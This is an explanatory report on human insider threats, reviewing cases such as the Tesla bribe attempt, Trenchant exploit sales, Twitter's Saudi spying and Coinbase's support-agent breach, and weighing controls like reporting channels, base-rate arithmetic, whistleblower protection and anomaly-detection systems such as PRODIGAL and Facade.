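In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, tried to recruit an employee at Tesla's battery plant in Nevada. According to Fortune (2020), the two had dinner and many rounds of drinks in Reno before Kriuchkov mentioned a "special project". He wanted the employee to put malware on Tesla's network so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom.

SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts the bribe at $500,000, while the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* puts it at $1 million. The figures may differ because the offer rose during negotiations. The employee would receive the money only after installing the malware.

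The employee told Tesla, which promptly called the FBI, according to the US Department of Justice. Agents listened in on later meetings and arrested Kriuchkov before he could leave the country. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served, followed by deportation. If the employee had refused and told nobody, Kriuchkov could have kept asking colleagues until one agreed.

Kriuchkov needed his recruit to act only once. An outsider who wants a steady supply of information usually has to keep paying for it, and each payment gives the insider a reason to continue. The outsider can also use the payments to threaten the insider, although no such threat is known in any of the cases below.

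### Volunteers and false employees

In April 2022 Peter Williams contacted a Russian broker under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell it one of his employer's hacking tools for about $240,000, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). Nobody is known to have recruited him. Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Its products include zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws unknown to the software's maker.

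The security news site identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which advertises its prices. In September 2023 it offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. Williams signed a $2 million contract that December. A public price list reduces the need for recruiters, because anyone who can steal an exploit can see who is buying and roughly what it is worth.

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the government. The FBI has warned that some also steal code and hold it to ransom. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be logging in from the United States.

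A worker like this can pass a background check because the check covers the real person whose identity the worker has stolen. An employer needs to confirm that the applicant is that person, for example by checking documents face to face and handing over the laptop at an office instead of posting it.

### Selling what staff could look up

Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for Twitter in the Middle East and North Africa. *Former Twitter employee sentenced to more than three years in prison* (Collier, 2022) describes a scheme to obtain users' phone numbers and birth dates for a Saudi government agent. According to the law firm Dorsey, the alleged payment was $300,000 for information about Saudi dissidents.

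Prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, and Ahmed Almutairi, an alleged go-between. In its 2019 complaint, the FBI alleged that Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts in about six months of 2015, and that neither employee's job required access to users' private information. Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, *The New York Times* reported in 2018. Twitter put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. The Justice Department believes Almutairi fled there too.

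A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received a 42-month sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for obstructing the FBI with a false invoice, because prosecutors had brought that charge in California and he had made the invoice at home in Seattle, as Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains. The ruling did not clear him of working for Saudi Arabia.

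Criminals used the same kind of access at Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange. They paid support staff outside the United States to collect customers' details, then posed as Coinbase employees to trick those customers into handing over their money. Coinbase (2025) told investors that its monitoring had caught staff opening records without a business need in previous months, and that it had fired them immediately. It concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after it received an email on May 11, 2025, demanding money for the stolen data.

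The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, which supplied support staff to Coinbase. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports the allegation that an employee in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024. She allegedly photographed up to 200 customer accounts a day, at $200 a picture, and recruited colleagues with an accomplice's help. A former employee claimed that team leaders and operations managers also took part.

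TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. Coinbase reported that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers. One person photographing 200 accounts on each of the about 110 working days from September to January could have copied 22,000, so reaching 69,000 at that rate would have taken at least four people. TaskUs could still be right about its own employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* reports that the company also says the criminals targeted other companies working for the same client.

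The alleged payments are harder to believe. At $200 a picture, 200 pictures a day would bring in $40,000 daily. The rate may have applied to only some pictures, or the employee may have shared the money.

Coinbase estimated its costs at between $180 million and $400 million. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). No agent seems to have been convicted by early December 2026.

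### Google's AI secrets and a start-up in China

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors later raised the number to more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of those chips into a supercomputer.

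No outsider is known to have paid him for the files. The Chinese technology company Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer while he was still at Google. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. He is therefore more like the people in CERT's records who stole designs for a new job or a competing business than like a paid agent.

Google detected the copying and reported it, but too late to stop the material from leaving the company. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government, The Standard reports.

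On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

Other recent cases in the chip industry concern hardware. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If the accusations are true, these insiders helped move restricted products, which does not require access to a company's secrets.

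### The manager who oversaw his own leak inquiry

Trenchant made Williams its general manager in October 2024. The same month, the FBI told the company that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry, and Williams supervised the investigator.

The inquiry found no compromise of the company's secure network, except that a former employee had connected to the internet from a device that was supposed to stay offline. In February 2025 Williams told one of his developers on a video call that the company suspected him of working for another firm. Trenchant later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He worked on iPhone exploits and said he had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors said Williams stood by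 while the company blamed somebody else for his conduct, but they did not accuse him of planting evidence.

Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, activity and logs on the secure network, including evidence that might have exposed him. As supervisor of the inquiry, he could also learn what the investigator had found. He kept stealing, and in June 2025 he signed another contract, for $500,000. He delivered the code days before an interview with the FBI.

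The FBI, whose agents he could not supervise, interviewed him twice as a cooperative witness. At the first interview he described the most likely way for an insider to take the code, and he later admitted that he had taken it that way. On August 6, about an hour into the second interview, the agents confronted him with his contracts, receipts for the payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed.

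The people with the most authority often have the most access, so they belong among the possible suspects. Trenchant made an understandable mistake in having its general manager oversee the inquiry, since he was the obvious choice. It could have first listed everyone with access to the missing code and excluded them all from running the inquiry. L3Harris could also have appointed an investigator who reported to its own board. The bank trader who hid $600 million in losses benefited from a similar weakness, because the auditors reported to his supervisor.

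An independent inquiry might still have failed to identify Williams, but it would have kept him from learning about its progress. Someone else would also have decided whether the evidence against the developer made sense.

The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that the manager was sentenced in February 2026 for stealing eight components over three years. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of $1.3 million under his plea agreement. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

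| Case | Access | Payment | Duration | What exposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | User data his job did not require | $300,000, allegedly | Late 2014 into 2015 | Public records do not make this clear | 42 months, with the sentence under review and one conviction overturned |
| Employee approached at Tesla | Company network | Up to $1 million offered, none accepted | About three weeks | The employee reported it | Recruiter jailed and deported |
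| Support agents, Coinbase | Customer records | $200 a picture, allegedly | September 2024 to January 2025, allegedly | Monitoring, then a ransom demand | One former agent arrested |
| Ding, Google | AI chip designs and software | None known for the files | About a year of uploads | Google detected it | 12 months minus a day |
| Williams, Trenchant | Everything on the secure network | About $1.3 million of $4 million promised | Over three years | Code reached a foreign broker | 87 months and $11.3 million |

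### Money, loyalty and coercion

By contrast, PERSEREC's 2008 report on American spies found that two-thirds of those who had begun spying since 1990 were volunteers, and that 80% had received no payment. Divided loyalties, such as an attachment to another country, had become a more common motive, and coercion was rare.

In four of the five technology cases, an outsider paid an employee or offered to. The difference is likely due in part to who wanted the information. A support agent has no ideological reason to photograph strangers' bank details, so a criminal has to pay the agent to do it. The five cases are well-known examples, so they cannot be used to estimate how common bribery is.

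Neither set of cases is good evidence that coercion is rare. An employee who gives in to threats against relatives has a strong reason to hide the threats, and one who resists may never become a case. Employers should therefore plan for coercion even though few recorded cases involve it.

Money also doesn't fully explain why Williams stole. He earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the three years he was stealing from it. His lawyer blamed stress and exhaustion, his brother described financial pressure, and prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury. Whatever his motive, his high salary did not stop him, and it made his spending less suspicious. Aldrich Ames could not have bought his house on a CIA salary, but Williams earned over $775,000 in 2024, so his $300,000 deposit on a house would not have looked odd.

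### Matching the control to the case

Restricting access would have helped most at Twitter. If the FBI was right that neither employee needed private user data, Twitter could have blocked their access to it without disrupting their work. Coinbase could not block its support agents from all customer data, because they have to look up customers, but it did limit what they saw. The company reported that agents could not reach customers' funds or passwords, and that the stolen data included only the last four digits of Social Security numbers. However, agents could see images of passports and driving licences, which Coinbase could have hidden until an agent had a reason to open them.

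A limit on bulk lookups restricts how much an agent can take with the remaining access. If each agent could open only 50 accounts a day without a supervisor's approval, a corrupt agent could photograph at most 5,500 customers' records over 110 working days, compared with 22,000 at the alleged rate. A better system would open an account only when the customer has contacted the company, much as an administrator's copies can be checked against the approved task. Blocking downloads would not have stopped an agent from photographing the screen with a phone.

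After the breach, Coinbase decided to open a support centre in the United States and invest more in detecting insiders. Its *Notice of Data Breach* also describes simulated attacks to find weak points. Test bribes could be part of such an exercise, though a company would have to design them to avoid tempting staff into misconduct or punishing them for hesitating.

Safe reporting worked at Tesla. Staff need to know whom to tell and to trust that their employer will not punish them for having dinner with a recruiter. Someone who has already accepted a small gift also needs a way out, or that mistake will tie them more closely to the outsider. The contact should not be the person's manager. If the allegations about TaskUs team leaders are true, an agent who reported a bribe to one of them might have been telling a member of the scheme. Safe reporting would not have helped with Williams, because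 nobody had approached him.

Hiring checks are more useful against false identities than against people who change later. Ding had worked for Google for about three years before his first known upload, and Williams had been at Trenchant or one of its predecessors for about six years before he contacted the broker. Williams had also worked for an Australian intelligence agency, which would have impressed most employers. A rule that all staff must disclose outside jobs and companies would have been more relevant to Ding. He could have lied, but a false answer would have given Google grounds to restrict his access without having to prove that he had stolen anything.

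### The danger of treating nationality as evidence

Foreign governments recruit people with ties to their countries, and PERSEREC found that American spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens or have foreign connections. These figures, like CERT's, have no comparison group, so they are not good evidence that employers should watch foreign-born staff more closely. Doing so would itself raise that group's share of the people caught.

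Suppose a company employs 500 people from one country and one of them secretly works for that country's government. Suspecting all 500 because of their nationality would mean suspecting 499 innocent people. Suspicion based on nationality would also have directed attention away from Williams, an Australian who sold to a Russian broker, and from Abouammo, a US and Lebanese citizen whom a jury convicted of working for Saudi Arabia.

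Ding's case shows how easily a link to a country can be mistaken for a link to its government. He had founded a Chinese company and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, but the judge found the evidence of espionage insufficient. In April 2025 the same judge had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports. The evidence for the theft convictions was the files Ding had taken, so they did not depend on whether he had links to the Chinese government.

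Suspicion can also discourage staff from reporting foreign pressure, which is what their employer most needs to hear about. An engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government may be targeted because of them. If she expects to lose her access or her job for reporting a threatening phone call, she has a reason to keep quiet. The employer could instead promise to help her and keep her report confidential, while applying the same copying limits and disclosure rules to everyone with her level of access.

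## Warning signs, reports from colleagues and false alarms

Employers depend on staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues as well as foreign pressure. Colleagues often see trouble before managers do, and most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had worried somebody at work before they attacked. But if employers look for the same behaviour, nearly everyone they find will be harmless.

### What people noticed before 49 acts of sabotage

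The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI found that the behaviour of 80% of the saboteurs had worried somebody. In 97% of those cases, people at work had noticed the behaviour, and in 74% it had consequences. Employers therefore often responded, but they probably treated the behaviour as ordinary misconduct, since such behaviour usually is no more than that.

More specific signs were less common. Of the saboteurs, 58% had told others about a grievance, negative feelings or a wish to cause harm, nearly always in conversation. In 31% of cases, somebody else knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities. The study's percentages imply 14 such cases, and co-workers knew in nine of them. About nine insiders (20%) made direct threats. All of them voiced the threat to somebody other than the target, and only one also made it to the target.

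One of the saboteurs, who installed software and provided technical support, emailed his employer that he would put very little effort into fixing modems if he had to take responsibility for it. He also emailed a co-worker that he might end up "pummeling" the company's owner. After he resigned, the owner let him keep his email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, he used fake accounts he had created to change the administrator passwords and delete the billing system. He had already emailed a relative and a former co-worker that he intended to harm the company.

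Only the first of these messages went to the employer. It was rude but did not prove that he was planning an attack. It was still a good reason to check for unknown accounts when he resigned, and the check would not have harmed him if he had been innocent.

### Why most alarms are false

The 80% figure is the share of saboteurs who had worried somebody, but a manager needs to know what share of the employees who worry somebody are saboteurs. That share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of staff who are malicious insiders.

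Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, five of them malicious. A test catches 80% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

True alarms = 5 × 0.80 = 4

False alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The test flags about 104 people, of whom four, or just under 4%, are malicious. It also misses one malicious insider.

These figures are invented, and a false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for something as common as lateness or arguing. The table compares the test with two signs from the 2005 study, using the study's detection rates but guessed false alarm rates.

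| What the organisation looks for | Malicious insiders flagged | Harmless staff flagged | Share of those flagged who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result on the test | 4 of 5 | 100 | 4% |
| Any worrying behaviour, if 20% of harmless staff show it | 4 of 5 | 1,999 | 0.2% |
| A direct threat, if 0.1% of harmless staff make one | 1 of 5 | 10 | 9% |

A direct threat is the most informative of the three, but an organisation that waited for one would miss four of the five insiders.

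Making the test more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all five insiders, the share of alarms that were true would rise only to about 5%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 7%. A second check that cleared nine out of ten innocent people and none of the guilty would leave four true alarms and ten false ones, so 29% of those still under suspicion would be malicious. But the second check has to be independent of the first. An employee going through a divorce may be both late and short-tempered, so finding the second sign after the first would add little evidence of sabotage.

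Now suppose that the organisation tests only its 300 privileged staff, and that the base rate among them is the same. The expected number of malicious insiders is 0.15, so the test gives an average of 0.12 true alarms and about three false ones. The share of true alarms is still just under 4%, and usually everyone flagged will be innocent. But the organisation has only about three false alarms to examine instead of 100, so it can look into each one carefully and discreetly. The test also covers the staff who could do the most damage.

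An alarm that is wrong 96% of the time can still be useful. In the example, someone the test has flagged is 77 times as likely to be malicious as the average employee. That justifies an easy, reversible step, such as checking whether the person's access still fits their job, but not an accusation or a dismissal. The same arithmetic applies to alarms from colleagues and from automated detectors.

### A suspicion about Ana Montes

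Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba. She regularly briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, according to the Center for Free Cuba's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*.

In 1996, according to the FBI, a colleague told a DIA security officer that he felt Montes might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing and he filed the matter away. He contacted the FBI after learning that it was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington.

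Accounts differ on when she first came under suspicion. The Washington Times (2003) dates it to 1994 and reports that DIA and FBI investigators could not prove she was a spy, so she kept passing secrets until they discovered her in late 1999. The Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group, writes that she first drew investigators' attention for her actions when Cuba shot down two civilian planes in February 1996. Whichever date is right, she kept spying for more than three years after she was first suspected. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and a judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison in 2002.

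The colleague was right, but most hunches of this kind are wrong, and the security officer had no evidence to act on. The interview was a poor test because a spy and an innocent analyst would both deny spying. The DIA could have followed the interview with checks that did not depend on her honesty, such as looking at whether she was seeking information outside her job.

The filed report became useful once the FBI had separate evidence that a Cuban agent existed, which is a good reason to keep reports that lead nowhere. But most of them will be about innocent people, so an employer should restrict who can read them and prevent them from quietly counting against someone's promotion.

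### What Jack Teixeira's unit knew

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he shared hundreds of pages of classified information, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

In December 2023, the Air Force inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit had noticed him seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it. The inspector general also concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to do what the rules required, according to WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023). The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed some of them from command.

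Teixeira's behaviour was a far more specific warning sign than an analyst's perceived sympathies. His job was to keep the computers working, but he was reading intelligence he did not need for that work. His supervisors could have reported this without having to predict a leak or judge his character, and security staff could then have restricted his access. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the people who knew the most would probably have shortened the leaks by several months.

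A federal court sentenced Jack Teixeira to 15 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. In March 2025 he pleaded guilty at a court-martial to obstructing justice. Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial* reports that his plea agreement called for a dishonourable discharge but no further confinement.

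### Why colleagues and managers stay silent

The inspector general found that some members of Teixeira's unit held back details because they feared that security officials would overreact. That fear is easier to understand given how rare malicious insiders are. In the example of 10,000 staff, there are 25 false alarms for every true one. Even if every true alarm stopped a malicious insider, reporting would do more good than harm only if the damage prevented was more than 25 times as bad as the harm a false alarm did to an innocent person. Sabotage easily meets that threshold if a false alarm leads only to an awkward conversation with a manager, but it may not if a false alarm ends a friend's career.

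An employer can therefore get more reports by reducing the harm a report can do to an innocent person. Staff have less reason to protect a colleague from the security office if they have seen it respond to a report by asking a few questions and correcting someone's access. Those who have seen it suspend people before investigating will probably wait to report a colleague until they are nearly certain, which may be too late.

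Colleagues also stay silent for other reasons. When several people have noticed the same thing, each may assume that somebody else has reported it, or know only part of the story, as in the case of the support technician's emails. A junior employee may fear retaliation, especially if the person behaving oddly is a manager. Others do not know whom to tell, or have reported something before and heard nothing back. Managers may also hold back because a report could reflect badly on their supervision or lose them a skilled employee. One FBI supervisor dismissed a warning about Robert Hanssen partly because no procedure required him to pass it on.

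The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI recommend a formal reporting process, written records of each report, and rules on who responds. They also want managers, security, human resources and lawyers to share what they know, so that someone can combine it. They suggest considering anonymous reports, which protect the person reporting but make it harder to ask follow-up questions and easier to report a colleague out of spite.

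These recommendations are reasonable, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the largest survey of fraud at work. But the recommendations could easily produce too many reports. If an employer tells staff to report anything unusual, it will receive many reports about lonely, tired or eccentric people. It would do better to ask staff to report a few specific acts, such as threatening damage, requesting a colleague's password or opening files unrelated to one's work. Staff should raise concerns about a colleague's general unhappiness with a manager who can help.

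### Fair treatment as prevention

Threats of punishment may have little effect on angry employees. In the 2005 study, 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences could be, which suggests that longer sentences would not have stopped many of them. This figure must come mostly from investigators and case files, because the researchers interviewed only one saboteur.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* proposes supplementing rules, monitoring and technical limits with what it calls positive deterrence. This means workforce practices that serve the interests of both employees and the employer, so that staff willingly behave in ways that reduce the risk.

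CERT tested part of this idea. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues first examined three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders. They used public sources to rate each insider's engagement with the job, connection with co-workers and perceived support from the organisation, on a scale from −2 to +2. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. The researchers acknowledge that three cases cannot establish a pattern, but the ratings led them to concentrate on support.

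They then surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider risk programmes. One person per organisation answered questions about how well it supported its staff, how fairly it treated them, and how often employees misused computers for theft or sabotage. Of the 25 responses, 23 were usable, but only about five of those were complete, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

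On the survey's five-point scales, organisations that scored one point higher on support reported about one point less misbehaviour on average (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). For fairness, the slope was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.12). Both results are statistically significant, but the first interval is so wide that the relationship with support could be weak or very strong.

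The design leaves several other explanations open. The same person rated both support and misbehaviour, so someone who liked their employer may have overstated the support and understated the misbehaviour. Frequent misbehaviour may have made managers stricter, which would make staff feel less supported. Or heavy monitoring may have both uncovered more misbehaviour and made staff feel distrusted. Much of the misbehaviour was probably minor, since one question asked about plagiarising a co-worker.

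Moore and colleagues write that they cannot generalise from the survey or show that support causes better behaviour. They say a better study would match employees who had misused computers with similar colleagues in the same organisation who had not, and ask both groups how their employer had treated them. They did not attempt it because few people would honestly report their own offences.

They also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 staff, and the model produced six insider incidents in 20 simulated years. The number halved when employees became dissatisfied half as quickly and recovered 50% faster. The model assumes that attackers are disgruntled staff, so this result is not independent evidence that disgruntlement leads to attacks. It also assumes that only 0.2% of disgruntled employees begin an attack in a given year. Nobody has measured that rate, but if it is roughly correct,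 a programme that treated disgruntled staff as suspects would be wrong about almost all of them.

Earlier research cited by Moore and colleagues also supports fair treatment. It links perceived support to less counterproductive behaviour at work in general, though most of it predates modern computer misuse. Unlike a warning-sign test, fair treatment does not require the employer to know who is dangerous. A proper grievance procedure also helps the harmless majority, so it may be worth having even if it never prevents an attack.

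Better management might have calmed some of the saboteurs who wanted revenge, but it would probably have done little to deter a spy like Montes, who was loyal to another country.

### When monitoring makes matters worse

Monitoring can give staff a new grievance. Gardner and colleagues report that a survey of people who run insider risk programmes found significant concern that strict controls could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, undermine trust and drive good staff away. The survey recorded practitioners' fears, so it does not show how often these harms occur or whether they lead to more attacks. A better test would introduce new monitoring in some randomly chosen offices before others, then compare resignations, grievances and rule-breaking between the two groups.

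The evidence that false alarms can hurt people is firmer. After Aldrich Ames's arrest, for example, some CIA employees' careers stalled over unresolved polygraph results.

In their guide, Gardner and colleagues advise investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. For example, if an administrator makes an unusual file transfer, an investigator should check whether a manager requested it before looking into the administrator's debts. They also argue that the right level of supervision depends on the work. Staff in a highly regulated workplace may accept close supervision, but people hired for their creativity may leave for a competitor because of it.

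Employers can limit the harm by monitoring sensitive actions more closely than people's moods. A log of every change to a payroll system applies to everyone regardless of mood, and staff can understand why it exists. Software that searches private messages for signs of unhappiness is more intrusive, and it would flag many people with good reasons to be unhappy.

### Keeping whistleblowing separate

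A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, such as fraud or danger to the public. The report is protected if the law forbids retaliation for it, and that usually depends on what the person discloses and to whom. An employee who gives an inspector general evidence of fraud through an approved channel is not misusing access, even if the report embarrasses the organisation.

Whistleblowers can show the same warning signs as insider threats. They may be angry with managers, argue with colleagues or take an unusual interest in records of a project they think is corrupt. A manager accused of wrongdoing also has a motive to describe the accuser as disgruntled. An insider risk programme that accepts that description without checking it can become a tool for retaliation, even if nobody running it intends this.

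This is particularly serious for people who need a security clearance, since they can lose their job without one. In testimony on whistleblower protection, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General described safeguards against using clearance decisions as reprisals. Employees could appeal a denial, with or without appearing before an administrative judge, and the appeals board had to explain its final decision in writing. The inspector general's office could also investigate adverse clearance and access decisions. President Obama's 2011 order on insider threat programmes protected lawful whistleblowing.

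Private employers can apply the same principles. They should never treat making a complaint as a warning sign. The people who receive complaints should not report to the insider risk team, and a manager named in a complaint should not decide whether the complainant keeps their access. If the employer restricts that access, it should be able to point to something the person did with it, such as copying unrelated customer records.

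Ignoring a complaint can also create a risk. The database expert in the 2005 study who deleted her former employer's data had first complained to human resources about colleagues' sexual remarks. At that point she had a legitimate grievance, and the employer needed to investigate her colleagues' behaviour rather than hers.

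## What logs and automated monitoring have caught

An employer that monitors sensitive actions rather than people's moods relies on its audit logs. These can help it detect an incident or identify the person responsible. In the older sabotage cases, they were much more useful for identifying the person.

### Noticing the damage and finding the culprit

In their 2005 study, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI found that 63% of the attacks came to light because something in the data or the system looked wrong, and 42% because a system failed (10% involved both). People outside the security staff, including supervisors and customers, detected 71% of the attacks, and sometimes a customer gave the first sign of trouble.

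System logs helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases, but auditing procedures did so in only 13%. Investigators identified 75% of the culprits by manual work alone. In 73% of the cases where they used logs, the logs included records of remote access.

In one case, a consultant who had set up an organisation's network could still log in to the administrator account after the contract ended. The new administrator noticed somebody probing the network and tightened its security, but the consultant got in again and took over more accounts. Investigators took several weeks to trace the connections to the consultant's home, using the server's logs and an internet provider's records.

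Most of the victims therefore had useful records but read them only after the damage was done, so logs did little to prevent harm in these cases. The study probably understates how much harm logs prevent, because it left out insiders who were stopped in time by someone reading the logs or deterred by the fear of monitoring.

Reading the logs earlier would have helped in some cases. The insider's planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 89% of those at least some of it was noticeable online, which comes to about a third of all cases. In the rest, the attack itself may have been the first sign in the logs. An alert at that point can limit the damage only if somebody responds quickly. Muneeb Akhter, for example, deleted about 96 databases in an hour.

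Monitoring tools have improved greatly since 2002, when the last of these attacks happened. The 2005 study described software for spotting unusual behaviour as expensive, "only minimally effective" and not widely available. Gardner and colleagues now recommend that employers establish a baseline of normal behaviour and combine information from several sources. Monitoring has caught insiders in recent cases, including some of Coinbase's support agents. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2005 measurements on recent sabotage, so how far the 13% figure has risen is unclear.

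### Six people who printed the same report

Logs can quickly identify an insider when investigators know exactly what leaked. On May 9, 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency's site in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to a news outlet a few days later.

*Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017) gives the FBI's account of how investigators identified Winner as the source of a leaked report. The agency that issued the report learned of the leak on May 30, when a news outlet asked about the report and supplied a copy. The pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and a check of their desk computers found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet. On June 3 she admitted to an FBI agent that she had printed the report and mailed it.

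Investigators identified Winner in four days, but the leak had gone undetected for three weeks, until the outlet got in touch. Her email contact with the outlet was a good reason to interview her first, though it did not prove she was the source, since people write to news outlets for many reasons. By contrast, the FBI could not list everyone who had known about the two sources it lost in the 1980s.

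The printing records would have been less useful if Winner had photographed her screen, because the agency would have had to start its search with everyone who had opened the report. Least privilege might have prevented the leak. Winner admitted she had no need to know what was in the report, yet she could open and print it.

### How anomaly detection works

Winner's agency knew which document to look for. Anomaly detection is meant for situations in which nobody has reported a problem. The software learns what normal activity looks like and gives a high score to anything that departs from it. A simple score is:

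Score = (today's count − usual count) ÷ usual variation

Suppose an engineer opens 40 files on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 10, and today she opens 90. Her score is 5, which is very unusual for her. But if her teammates are opening an average of 80 files today, with a standard deviation of 20, her score against them is only 0.5, and the team probably has a deadline.

Comparing employees with their peers can also expose habitual misuse. The analyst who copied 20,000 mortgage records every Sunday would soon have looked normal compared with his own past, but not with his colleagues. The software therefore combines both scores, here by averaging them, and ranks the results for a human analyst to examine.

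| Employee (invented scores) | Against own past | Against peers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer copying plans before resigning | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Analyst copying records every Sunday | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Engineer with a deadline | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

An analyst with time for one case would start with the designer. Real systems combine many more signals, such as emails, printing and the use of portable drives. None of these signals measures intent, and the designer may have permission to take the plans.

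### Two trials on real staff

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called ADAMS in the summer of 2011 to find suspect insiders before they did damage, according to Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011). *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, describes a system that the programme tested on the real computer activity of 5,500 users. The data covered 16 months between September 2012 and February 2014, and monitoring software recorded about 1,000 events per user on each active day.

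An independent team inserted fictional misconduct into the records of some of these real users. It invented 28 scenarios, such as colleagues secretly planning a rival business, and used them 54 times in different versions. The developers learned the details only after running their detectors.

The developers measured how often the system ranked a randomly chosen day with inserted misconduct above a randomly chosen ordinary day. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. The system's combined score got it right 75% to 93% of the time, depending on the month. The combined score usually came close to the best single detector, which was useful because the best detector kept changing. It also generally beat detectors designed for one type of insider, such as saboteurs.

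These percentages are a poor measure of an analyst's workload. The average across the individual scenarios was 87%, so 13% of ordinary days ranked above a typical day of misconduct. Each month had about 150,000 days of user activity to rank, which would produce about 19,500 false leads. It matters more whether at least one day of misconduct ranks near the top. In October 2012, one detector ranked a day from one inserted conspiracy 13th and a day from another 17th, so an analyst could have found both by reviewing 17 days. But that was the best detector for those conspiracies, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

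Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because they did not know whether any of the real users were misbehaving.

Google has used a system called Facade since 2018. Facade scores an employee's access to a document or database by comparing facts about the employee, such as their team and meetings, with a record of who has opened it before. A high score means that the employee is unlike the people who normally use it. Google trained Facade without examples of real attacks, using real accesses as examples of normal behaviour and random pairings of employees and resources as examples of suspicious behaviour (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). The system also discards alerts when several similar colleagues open similar material, since they probably have a shared business reason.

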